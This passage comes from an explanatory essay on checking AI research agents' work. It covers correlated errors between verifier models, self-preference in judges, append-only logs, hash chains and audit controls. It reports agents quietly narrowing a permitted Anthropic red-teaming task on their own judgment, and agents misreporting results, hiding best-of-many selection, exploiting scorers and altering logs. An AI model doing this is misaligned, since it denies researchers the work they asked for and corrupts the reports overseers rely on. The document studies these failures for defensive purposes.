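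A larger gap is that the argument covers only sabotage. A model with no bad intentions can still repair a test wrongly. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the serious error is often a score that is too low. If a bug makes a third of the tasks crash and the script counts each crash as a failure, the tested model looks less capable than it is. A team that expected a low score may not look for the bug.

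Anthropic could have kept Opus 4.6 away from the tests altogether. That would have removed the conflict of interest, but it would also have deprived a team on a deadline of a capable debugger, and unfixed bugs distort results too. An older model could have done some of the work. The most practical compromise is probably to let the new model propose repairs and have a person approve them, but Anthropic warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Someone who approves 40 changes in an evening provides little independent review.

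After each repair, the team can rerun the test on an older model whose score it already knows, a safeguard that depends less on that person's attention. If the older model's score changes, the repair has changed the measure and somebody must explain why. This check would miss a repair that affects only the new model, for example because only the new model writes its answers in a certain format.

Anthropic says it is monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it. It has also corrected scores after release. In one web-search test, an improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions, so the team removed the leaked answers and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This small correction shows why the owner of an evaluation should be able to return to it after the deadline.

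### Cost, delay and small teams

The main burden of separating these roles is usually staff time and delay rather than computer time. People have to maintain the final questions, read the verifier's findings and make decisions, and agents sit idle in the meantime. If the head of the team had to approve each of 20 training runs, she would soon approve them without checking them.

Most runs do not need all four roles. The agent can test any number of checkpoints on the practice questions, using a locked script and no human involvement. The researcher needs the final test, the verifier and the approver only for a checkpoint that other work will build on. NIST's standard also bases the requirement on the stakes. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists AC-5, the separation-of-duties control, for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones.

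One person can put much of this separation in place. Ganesan worked alone with a laptop and a cloud account. He used about $180 worth of language models in six days of work on fourteen problems, and three fully automatic runs, including all the checks by other agents, cost another $27. His agents ran in isolated environments that did not contain the scoring programs, the private test data or his credentials. The system recorded the agents' tool calls itself rather than relying on their reports of what they had run. It also held back any change to its own prompts or tools that improved the score by an unusually large amount, so he could review it first.

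These measures separated the agents from the scoring but did not divide Ganesan's own roles among different people. For the main results, he chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs with an AI assistant, launched the runs and verified the outcomes. Agents were able to exploit two of his scoring programs for a full round before he repaired them. He saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the isolated environments, but he did not search the transcripts systematically for any.

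A researcher in Ganesan's position could first move the test script and the final questions to an account that the agent cannot use. She could then run the final test herself and give the report and files to a fresh agent for checking. Before trusting the script, she should run it on a file of correct answers, a file that is half right and a file of wrong answers, and confirm that the scores fall in that order, from highest to lowest. This check would probably have exposed the reversed score in Ganesan's system.

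She still needs another person for some decisions, because she may have misunderstood what the benchmark measures, and every agent she instructs would share that misunderstanding. A colleague could spend half an hour checking the questions and the scoring rule before the project begins, which takes less time than reviewing every run. If the result will affect a release or a large budget, the colleague should also see the final evidence before she acts on it.

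## How far a second model is an independent check

A fresh agent is the cheapest checker for the fine-tuning report, but it may run on the same model as the builder. If that model tends to mistake a practice score for a final score, both agents will tend to do so, even if they use separate accounts. Two checkers are independent only if one is no more likely to miss a fault when the other has missed it.

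### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the builder checks its own report before a verifier does, and each misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time (20% × 20%).

Correlated error means that the two tend to miss the same faults. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. If each misses a share m of the faults, then

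share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the second checker copies the first one's verdict on a share ρ of the faults and judges the rest independently, both miss a fault with probability m when the verdict is copied and m² when it isn't. The overall probability that both miss a fault is then ρm + (1 − ρ)m², which is the same formula rearranged.

If each checker misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%, of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, 120 get past both checkers, compared with 40 if their misses were independent. An independent verifier would catch 80% of the faults that the builder missed, but this one catches only 40%. At ρ = 1, it catches none of the faults that the builder missed.

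Two different models can still make correlated errors, because some faults are harder to see and any two checkers will tend to miss them. Reworded test questions in the training data are one example. A verifier from another company can therefore lower the correlation ρ but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

### Models from different developers share mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests and ran each on a million random inputs.

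At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common cause was a geometry mistake. Many agents drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle. Using another company's agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent products that the team could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

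A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program had caused more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote removes a mistake that only one program makes. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of its programs made the same mistake.

Models' errors also overlap on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent.

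*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, suggests the same. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not show which one.

The 60% and 87% measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of ρ, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. They matter because a verifier often checks work by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. If it makes the same mistake as the builder, the answers match and it approves the work. Kim and colleagues found that judges working this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

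*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the gap between models and humans is only a rough guide.

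### Judges and their own work

A model may also favour its own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked that ability to a preference for it. Such studies are hard to interpret, since a strong model may rank its own answers highly because they are good.

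*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares different judges' rankings of the same answer to distinguish favouritism from answer quality. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the two-place difference is evidence of favouritism. If the outside judges also rank it first, there is no such evidence.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests verifiers only on wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, after allowing for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. This can happen without favouritism, because a model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when checking. Removing the author's name from a report therefore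 does not make the verifier independent.

A judge's bias towards its own output can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested, all of which handle images as well as text, and signs of a preference among models built on the same base, Qwen. GPT-4o's bias was relatively low. The effect does not appear everywhere. The judges in BAITBENCH showed no significant favouritism, and the second judge that passed twice as many *Into the Unknown* papers was more lenient towards every group of agents.

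Khullar and colleagues studied whether a model rates the same work more favorably when it is presented as the model's own. They asked models to write fixes for software bugs and then rate the fixes for correctness. In one condition, the model rated the fix in a new conversation, where it was presented as something a user had supplied. In others, the model rated the fix in the same reply that produced it or in its next turn.

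When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it rated a fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Ratings of bad fixes rose most, so the bias was worst where a check was most needed. In one test, the bias made the model five times as likely to approve insecure code.

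The position of the code in the conversation affected the model's score, but telling the model that it had written the code typically changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. More room to reason did not consistently help, but moving the work to a new conversation largely avoids the problem. Telling a model to "check your report before you submit it" is therefore a poor substitute for a separate session.

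The bias is also easy to miss. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's fixes, it separated good from bad about 99% of the time, even when the fixes were presented as its own earlier work. A team that tests its verifier on old examples could conclude that it works well, then use it on the verifier's own output, where it works less well. The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so the size of the effect in a nine-hour training run is unknown.

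### Why a second look can still work

A verifier that shares the builder's weaknesses still has some advantages over it. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier running on the same model can focus on one claim, while the builder had to do everything at once. The verifier can look up a source or repeat a calculation that the builder skipped. If it sees several attempts at the same task, it can use their disagreements to decide what to check.

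The best evidence that checking by a second model works on research comes from a test based on two teams' unpublished papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a "shadow evaluation", in which they gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and $3,000 of model use, then asked authors from the two teams to review the results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers had told the orchestrator to double-check its subagents' work.

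The team found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. The agents also began with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when the experiments did not support them. The team found no significant reward hacking. This record is much better than that of the reports in OverclaimBench, although the agents there were not told to double-check anyone's work.

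Five out of five is encouraging but weak evidence. The study covers only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots, and any false report that both the orchestrator and the researchers missed would not be counted. The study also had no comparison run without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

Checking the design of the research was harder. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft. It never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject", whereas the human reviewers gave a reject and a strong reject. It raised many of the experts' objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. One paper accurately reported that a few detection methods had failed, but it concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the expert called a "huge leap".

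Kirgis and colleagues add that the reviewer might have rejected any paper. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

### Capability or independence

A team choosing a verifier may have to choose between a strong model from the builder's own family and a weaker one from another family. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 artifacts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors.

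In the main comparison, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. When two checkers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They shared 65 misses, which is a moderate correlation (ρ of about 0.31). But each model missed so many errors that even two independent reviewers with the same miss rates would have let more than a third through.

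Two fresh Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, so replacing one of them with a GPT-5.4 review clearly helped, but that may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the pairs, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session, so a weak model is a doubtful choice of reviewer even when it comes from a different company.

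The type of work may matter too. Claude did best on the code, but every outside model did better than Claude on the tutorials. Outside models also raised some false alarms, such as reporting that a tool Claude had mentioned did not exist.

These results need caution, partly because software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best set. Claude had also planted the errors itself, according to Song's logs. A model may recognise an error it can plant on purpose more easily than one it makes through misunderstanding, so the experiment may understate the value of an outside model for catching the builder's unintended mistakes.

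Reviewing in a fresh session made a clear difference for Khullar and colleagues, but it barely helped here, with no significant gain over reviewing in the original conversation. This could be because Claude was not defending mistakes it had made in the original conversation.

### Which check for which fault

The table sets out what each kind of check can reasonably be expected to catch in the running example.

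| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Claims that the files contradict, such as a best score reported as an average | Mistakes the model makes every time, such as misunderstanding which data is the test set |
| Different developer's model | Much the same, and some of the builder model's habitual mistakes | Hard faults and misconceptions that most models share |
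| Deterministic test | The exact fault it looks for, every time, such as a word-for-word copy of a test question | Faults nobody wrote a test for, and errors in the test itself |
| Human expert | A benchmark that does not measure the task, or a conclusion that does not follow | Small discrepancies in long logs, and faults in work that already looks approved |

A deterministic test, such as the number checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built, applies fixed rules. Ding and colleagues argue that an outside check of this kind, or a held-out measurement, restores more independence than a panel of models does, because the builder cannot write the result. A test loses that advantage if the builder also writes the test, as Claude Fable 5 did with its faulty completeness check.

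There can also be too few tests to catch rare failures. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 48 programs passed all 200 acceptance tests, but 21 of them later failed on at least one input. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues note that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But people differ from models in training and experience, and in the shadow evaluation the experts were better at seeing which objection mattered most. A sensible way to check the 54% figure is to have a program first compare it with the results file, then have a strong model check the method, and save the expert's time for judging whether the test measures what the researcher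 wants.

### When people copy the verifier

The expert is no longer an independent check if she relies on the verifier. Suppose she and the verifier would each independently miss 20% of faults, but she is busy and accepts its verdict without looking in half of the cases. 12% of faults then get past both of them. This is the same result as for two models with a correlation of 0.5, because she copies half of the verdicts. If she accepts every verdict, the share rises to 20% and her review catches none of the faults the verifier missed.

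Over-trust is hard to avoid because trusting the verifier is usually reasonable. If it has been right 50 times, a reviewer has little reason to open the files the next time. Ding and colleagues describe the aim as appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case. To do this, the reviewer has to form a view of each case, and she is less likely to do so when she receives a polished report that has already been approved.

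Agents can also trust a second opinion too much. In the shadow evaluation, one outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Ding and colleagues warn that models in a debate may give up a correct answer when another model confidently disagrees. Verifiers should therefore reach their verdicts before seeing each other's, and the expert should write down her own before reading theirs.

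The researcher can estimate the correlation in her own organisation by collecting 100 faults she has already confirmed in earlier reports, including some by the verifier's own model. She gives the reports to the verifier and to a colleague who has not seen them. If each misses 20 faults and their misses are independent, about 4 faults should get past both. If 12 do, the correlation is about 0.5. She should then look at those 12 to see what kind of check would have caught them.

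## What to log, and who may write the log

A program, a second model or a colleague checking the 54% can only compare the report with the records that exist. If the only other record is the agent's own notes, the check can show only whether the agent's two accounts agree.

### Three records of one run

Besides the report, a run can leave two kinds of log.

An agent-written log is a file in which the agent records each experiment as it goes, with entries such as "seed 2, 256 correct". The log is usually more reliable than the report because the agent writes each entry soon after the event, but the agent still decides what to include. In BAITBENCH, one agent often logged nothing, and asking agents to assess each experiment while logging it did not reduce reward hacking.

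Captured logs, such as the transcript, are those that the harness or the platform beneath it (the system that schedules jobs and stores files) writes automatically. Only these logs are independent of what the agent reports.

Even a captured log contains many of the agent's own statements. If the agent writes "I compared all 20,000 examples" in a message, the log proves only that it wrote the sentence. Evidence of the comparison itself would be in the tool calls. Similarly, if the agent's own script prints "accuracy 54%", the log proves only that the script printed this line. The number is better evidence if it comes from a locked evaluator.

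The harness records that the agent ran a script, but usually not which files the script opened or which jobs it started on other machines, so the platform has to record those. If an agent can rewrite its own harness, as self-improving agents do, the harness's log is no longer independent of the agent.

The captured log should include the settings each job actually used. Yu and colleagues found in their 30 attempts to reproduce experiments that agents reduced the batch size or the number of passes through the data to fit the hardware, and left the change out of the final report. A log that copied the settings from the agent's plan would also omit the change.

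### What a stranger needs to trace the 54%

Suppose someone joins the team a year later and wants to know where the 54% came from. The researcher has left, and nobody remembers the project. The newcomer needs:

- a run identifier, which is a unique label that connects the report to one particular run;
- the code version, meaning the exact state of the training code at the time;
- hashes of the training data and the checkpoint (a hash is the same thing as a digest, the short code that changes if the file does);
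- the random seed and the settings;
- the version of the test script and of the questions;
- every attempt, including those that crashed or scored badly;
- the name of whoever approved the result.

The table shows an entry the platform might write when the team head accepts the checkpoint. The values are invented, and the hashes are much shorter than real ones.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 131, 6 October 2026, 14:32 UTC |
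| Event | Checkpoint accepted as new baseline |
| Run identifier | finetune-0412-c |
| Code version | 7c1e90b |
| Training data | 20,000 examples, hash 9f2a; source in entry 88 |
| Checkpoint | Hash c51d |
| Seed and settings | Seed 3, two passes through the data, batch size 32 |
| Evaluator | Test script 1.4, hash 08be; questions, hash 77a0 |
| Result | 270 of 500 correct (54.0%) |
| Baseline | 250 of 500 correct (50.0%), same evaluator, entry 90 |
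| All attempts | Four started: one crashed, the others scored 252, 256 and 270 |
| Tested by | Researcher's evaluation account |
| Approved by | Head of team, own account |
| Hash of previous entry | e6b4 |

The newcomer first computes the hash of the stored checkpoint. If the hash is c51d, this is the file the researcher tested. She can then run version 1.4 of the test script on it and should get about 270 right again. The result may differ slightly if the hardware or software libraries have changed, so the platform should record those too. The list of attempts shows that 54% was the best of three scores. If the report calls 54% an average, she can tell that the agent made a mistake, because the average is 51.9%.

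Of all these fields, the list of attempts is perhaps the one an agent's report is most likely to leave out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, an experiment by Owen (2026) in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

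Reviewers cannot easily make up for a missing list of attempts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents assigned different personas analysed the same data to answer the same question. They often reached opposite conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed with a majority of human experts. The paper therefore proposes having agents try many plausible analyses and log all of them, so that readers can see whether the reported result is typical.

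A list of attempts is useful only if it is complete, and the agent should not compile it. The platform's job scheduler already records how many training jobs it ran. If the log lists three attempts but the scheduler ran 20 jobs, somebody should ask about the other 17.

### Linking the files with PROV

The entry is easier to follow if all the tools describe the links between files in the same way. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general vocabulary for this with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so in PROV the researcher is an agent too.

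The standard relations between these types are enough to describe the running example:

- the results file *was generated by* the final test;
- the final test *used* the checkpoint, the test script and the questions;
- the checkpoint *was generated by* the training job;
- the training job *used* the original model and the 20,000 examples;
- the training job *was associated with* the language-model agent, which *acted on behalf of* the researcher.

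A program can follow these links backwards from the 54% to the training data, or forwards from the data to every result that depends on it.

When a fixed aspect of an entity changes, the result is a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car after somebody drives it to Cambridge. Likewise, if the agent trains the checkpoint a little more, the result is a new entity with a new hash. The 54% score stays linked to the old checkpoint, and the new one has no score until somebody tests it.

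W3C also warns that using one thing while producing another does not prove that the first influenced the second. For example, a training script may open two datasets but skip every row of one because of a formatting error. A log of opened files would list both datasets, although only one affected the checkpoint.

PROV can also describe where the provenance record itself came from, so a team can mark which links the platform captured and which the agent added.

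Ding and colleagues point out that the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, which planned and ran experiments on yeast, already produced records like this. They logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form.

### Checking where the data came from

A complete record can still lead back to bad data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether agents notice when a dataset they find online is misleading. They took existing datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered copies to support false conclusions. They kept these copies in private storage that only the agents under test could search. They asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset.

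The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of the 450 runs. In about half of all runs, the final write-up presented the false conclusion without any caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Prompts that asked for a critical analysis made the false conclusion less common but did not improve detection. Some agents questioned the genuine dataset and accepted the altered one. Others made claims about the altered data that its description did not support, such as that it came from a pre-registered study (one whose plan the researchers had published in advance).

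Hashes don't help here, because the agent analysed exactly the file it had downloaded. The log also has to include where the file came from, who published it, which version the agent took, and what the agent compared it with. In the running example, entry 88 is there to record this.

Gyevnár and colleagues also tested a check of this kind in a second set of 450 runs, split equally between three conditions. In one condition, the agents were warned that data might be manipulated and had to audit each dataset by looking for papers that cite it, signs of its popularity, statistical anomalies and conflicts with related datasets. The agents detected the manipulation in 77% of these 150 runs, and none of the runs ended in the false conclusion without a caveat. In another condition, the agents were only told to behave like rigorous scientists, and 17% of the runs still ended in the false conclusion.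 The most informative signs were conflicts with related datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values.

Zero out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and a more careful forger might succeed more often. Gyevnár told the Hungarian news site Qubit (*Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*) that the audit relies partly on signals that are easy to manipulate, such as download counts. The experiments involved data analysis, not training, so the rates may differ for an agent that collects fine-tuning examples.

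Gyevnár is not optimistic about finding such cases afterwards, because every publication would have to state which data it used and how. That is hard across all of science, but an organisation can require its own agents to log this information. If a dataset later turns out to be bad, the team can search the log for the dataset's hash and find every checkpoint trained on it, then every model trained from those checkpoints.

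### Append-only logs and hash chains

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can change it unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. If the researcher finds an error in entry 131, she adds a correction as a new entry and leaves the original in place.

Systems differ in how firmly they prevent edits to a log. NIST distinguishes write-once media, such as recordable CDs, from media with a write-protect switch, such as some USB drives. A folder that an administrator can make editable again is closer to the USB drive.

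A hash chain makes changes visible even if the storage does not prevent them. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The hash function H always gives the same code for the same text, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same code. The codes in the following example are invented.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
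|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed 1: 252 correct | none | 4b1c |
| 2 | Seed 2: 256 correct | 4b1c | e07a |
| 3 | Seed 3: 270 correct | e07a | 91d3 |

If somebody later changes 256 to 266 in entry 2, the entry's hash will no longer be e07a, so it won't match the value stored in entry 3. Anyone who recomputes the hashes can see that the chain is broken at that point.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes, so the chain is not enough. The last hash would then differ from 91d3, but only someone who had kept a copy of 91d3 would notice. Someone with that copy could also tell if the last entry had been removed, even though entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without it. The researcher should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place that nobody working on the run controls. NIST also suggests signing hashes with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching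 public key can check where they came from.

If the chain is intact and ends in the saved hash, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the earlier entries since the researcher saved that hash. This gives no protection against changes made before then, so saving the hash every hour protects the log better than saving it every week.

An intact chain can still contain false entries. If a broken test script reports 270 when the real count is 250, the chain preserves the wrong number. The log can also be incomplete, because a training job that never passed through the logging system leaves no gap in the chain. The locked evaluator helps with false entries, and comparing the log with the scheduler's list of jobs helps with missing ones.

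### Who controls the log

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, which includes the separation-of-duties control, also has a family of controls for audit records. NIST (2025) issued the current release, 5.2.0, mainly to make software updates more secure. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current text of the audit controls. (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services.)

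The most important control here is AU-9, Protection of Audit Information. It requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. The numbers in brackets in the table refer to optional additions to AU-9.

| Control | Requirement | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | Entry 131 |
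| AU-5 | Alert someone if logging fails | The researcher learns promptly that the log has stopped |
| AU-9(2) | Store records on a physically separate system | The log is not on the training machine |
| AU-9(3) | Protect records with cryptography | Signed hashes |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Neither the agent nor the researcher can switch it off |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting records | The head of the team and a system administrator |
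| AU-10 | Keep irrefutable evidence of who did what | The head of the team signs the approval with her own key |
| AU-11 | Keep records for a set period | As long as any model trained from the checkpoint is in use |

None of these requirements mentions language models, but AU-10 and the control that limits access also cover software acting on a person's behalf. NIST leaves many details to the organisation, such as how long to keep the records and whom to alert.

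AU-9(4) applies to people as much as to agents. NIST's reason is that somebody with privileged access who is also being audited could block the logging or change the records. The researcher has a stake in the 54% too, so somebody else should manage her project's log.

FedRAMP requires AU-9 in all three classes on its list, but it requires separate storage and cryptographic protection only in the class with the most controls. Separate storage should have a higher priority when agents do the work, because an agent often has complete control of the machine it trains a model on. In tests in 2026, agents altered records they could write to, and Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that some agents in a METR study tried to hide what they had done. Logs should therefore be kept where the agents can't access them.

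The agent can still keep its own log, which is often the best explanation of why it tried something. The agent may also read the captured log, for example to look up an earlier score, except for entries about the final test questions.

### Making reports match the log

A log is useful only if reports have to match it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that accepts an agent's claim of success only if it matches a machine record. Before a task begins, the agents submit a contract that names the run, the files it will produce, and the results to record, with a permitted range for each result. The system rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD".

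After the run, a program looks it up in MLflow, an open-source tool that records machine-learning experiments. The program checks that the run exists and finished and that all the promised files are there. If the contract requires particular results, the program also checks that they are within their ranges. The claim goes into the report only if it passes every check.

Chen tried eight short tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under three arrangements. When the agents were only prompted to criticise their own work, they claimed success on all eight tasks, but the program could not verify any of these claims. When Chen added the check after each run, two tasks failed it, though Chen's tables disagree on whether five or six passed. When Chen also added the contract check, seven tasks passed, and the system blocked the eighth before it started because its contract contained a placeholder.

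In the zero out of eight result, "unverified" means only that no matching record existed, and a claim could still be true. Logging to MLflow was optional in the first arrangement, so the agents may have done work without recording it there.

The benefit of the contract check is also easy to overstate, because Chen counts the two failures in the second arrangement as false claims even though the program caught both before they reached a report. The check mostly saves time by stopping the agents from carrying out runs that cannot pass. However, the task it blocked had passed in the second arrangement. The whole set took 26 minutes with both checks, compared with 24 without any.

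Chen ran each task only once per arrangement and argues that repetition is unnecessary because a record either exists or doesn't. But whether an agent creates the record can vary from one run to the next. In one task, the agent finished the work but did not save a required file to MLflow. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how often current agents make false claims.

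In the running example, this system would stop an agent that wrote 54% after the final test crashed, because the agent would have no finished run to cite. But it would not catch an agent that reported its best score as an average, because 54% and 51.9% both fall within the permitted range of 0% to 100%, and the program does not compare the report's wording with the record. The claim-to-evidence checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built does, but it can miss mix-ups this close.

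The agents' own code writes the results to MLflow, so a made-up score could also go undetected. The researcher can prevent this by running the locked test from her own account and having the platform log the score. The agent's report can then cite entry 131, where the platform recorded the 54%.

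## Reviewing logs with samples, automated scanners and people

The platform in the running example keeps a full record of every training run, but the researcher has other work and may never open it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a case in which an agent wrote down what had gone wrong, but the researchers did not find out for three days.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on the document, describes how Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitoring software but makes a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and mostly followed the scores, the datasets and summaries.

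One agent became concerned that it was helping to get data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the task was legitimate research, but decided to only refine existing techniques and stop looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same, while the scores still looked normal. Three days later, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had stopped looking for new techniques.

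The problem presumably didn't show in the scores because they measured the datasets the agents submitted, and a refined version of an old technique can score well. Similarly, the agent in the running example could decide to adjust the settings instead of collecting new training data, and then truthfully report 54%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the agents were at fault. He asks whether Anthropic should want Claude to invent ways of making models misbehave, and argues that a model that will refuse needs the freedom to say so. He calls the case a failure of process, and perhaps also of trust. That seems fair to the agents, but a refusal written in a file nobody reads affects the research in much the same way as a refusal the agent never mentions.

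Neither the essay nor Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic changed anything because of the notebook. At the end of August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its automated review of stored transcripts to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, as part of a wider tightening of its evaluations and training. The review looks for deliberate sabotage of a task, among other things, so it might catch a similar case. It could also miss one, because an agent that openly explains why it is narrowing its work does not look much like a saboteur.

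### How many runs to read

The simplest kind of review is to pick some runs at random and read them. Suppose 5% of an organisation's runs are bad, meaning that a careful reader of the transcript would find a serious fault. Each run the researcher picks has a 95% chance of being fine, so for *n* runs

chance of seeing at least one bad run = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 59 runs, 0.95ⁿ is about 0.049, which gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Rarer faults need much larger samples.

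| Share of runs that are bad | Random runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a reviewer reads 59 runs and finds nothing wrong, she has good evidence that the share of bad runs is below 5%, but not that it is close to zero. If 2% of runs were bad, a sample of 59 would still contain none about 30% of the time.

The calculation assumes that she recognises every bad run she reads. If she notices only half of them, she needs 119 runs instead of 59. Some faults are easy to miss even in a transcript, such as a claim to have read 221 files when the tool calls show 175. She can make up for this by deciding beforehand what to compare with the tool calls, for example every statement in the report that begins "I checked".

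The sample also has to be random. The essay on the notebook case recommends pulling raw outputs and low-level logs at random rather than relying on examples the model presents. A person who opens whichever transcripts look interesting or short isn't sampling at random either.

A random sample can also miss the runs that matter most. If 50 of 1,000 runs produced checkpoints that other work will build on, a sample of 59 would include only about three of them. The researcher would do better to read the logs from all 50 and sample the other 950 separately.

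Reading the transcripts of 59 runs takes about 30 hours at half an hour each, and looking for a fault that affects 1% of runs takes about 150 hours. An organisation that wants to find rare faults therefore needs software to do most of the reading.

### Building a transcript scanner

A transcript scanner is a program that searches transcripts for a particular kind of event. It may look for fixed patterns, such as a command that opens the folder with the test questions, or it may give each transcript to a language model with a question to answer.

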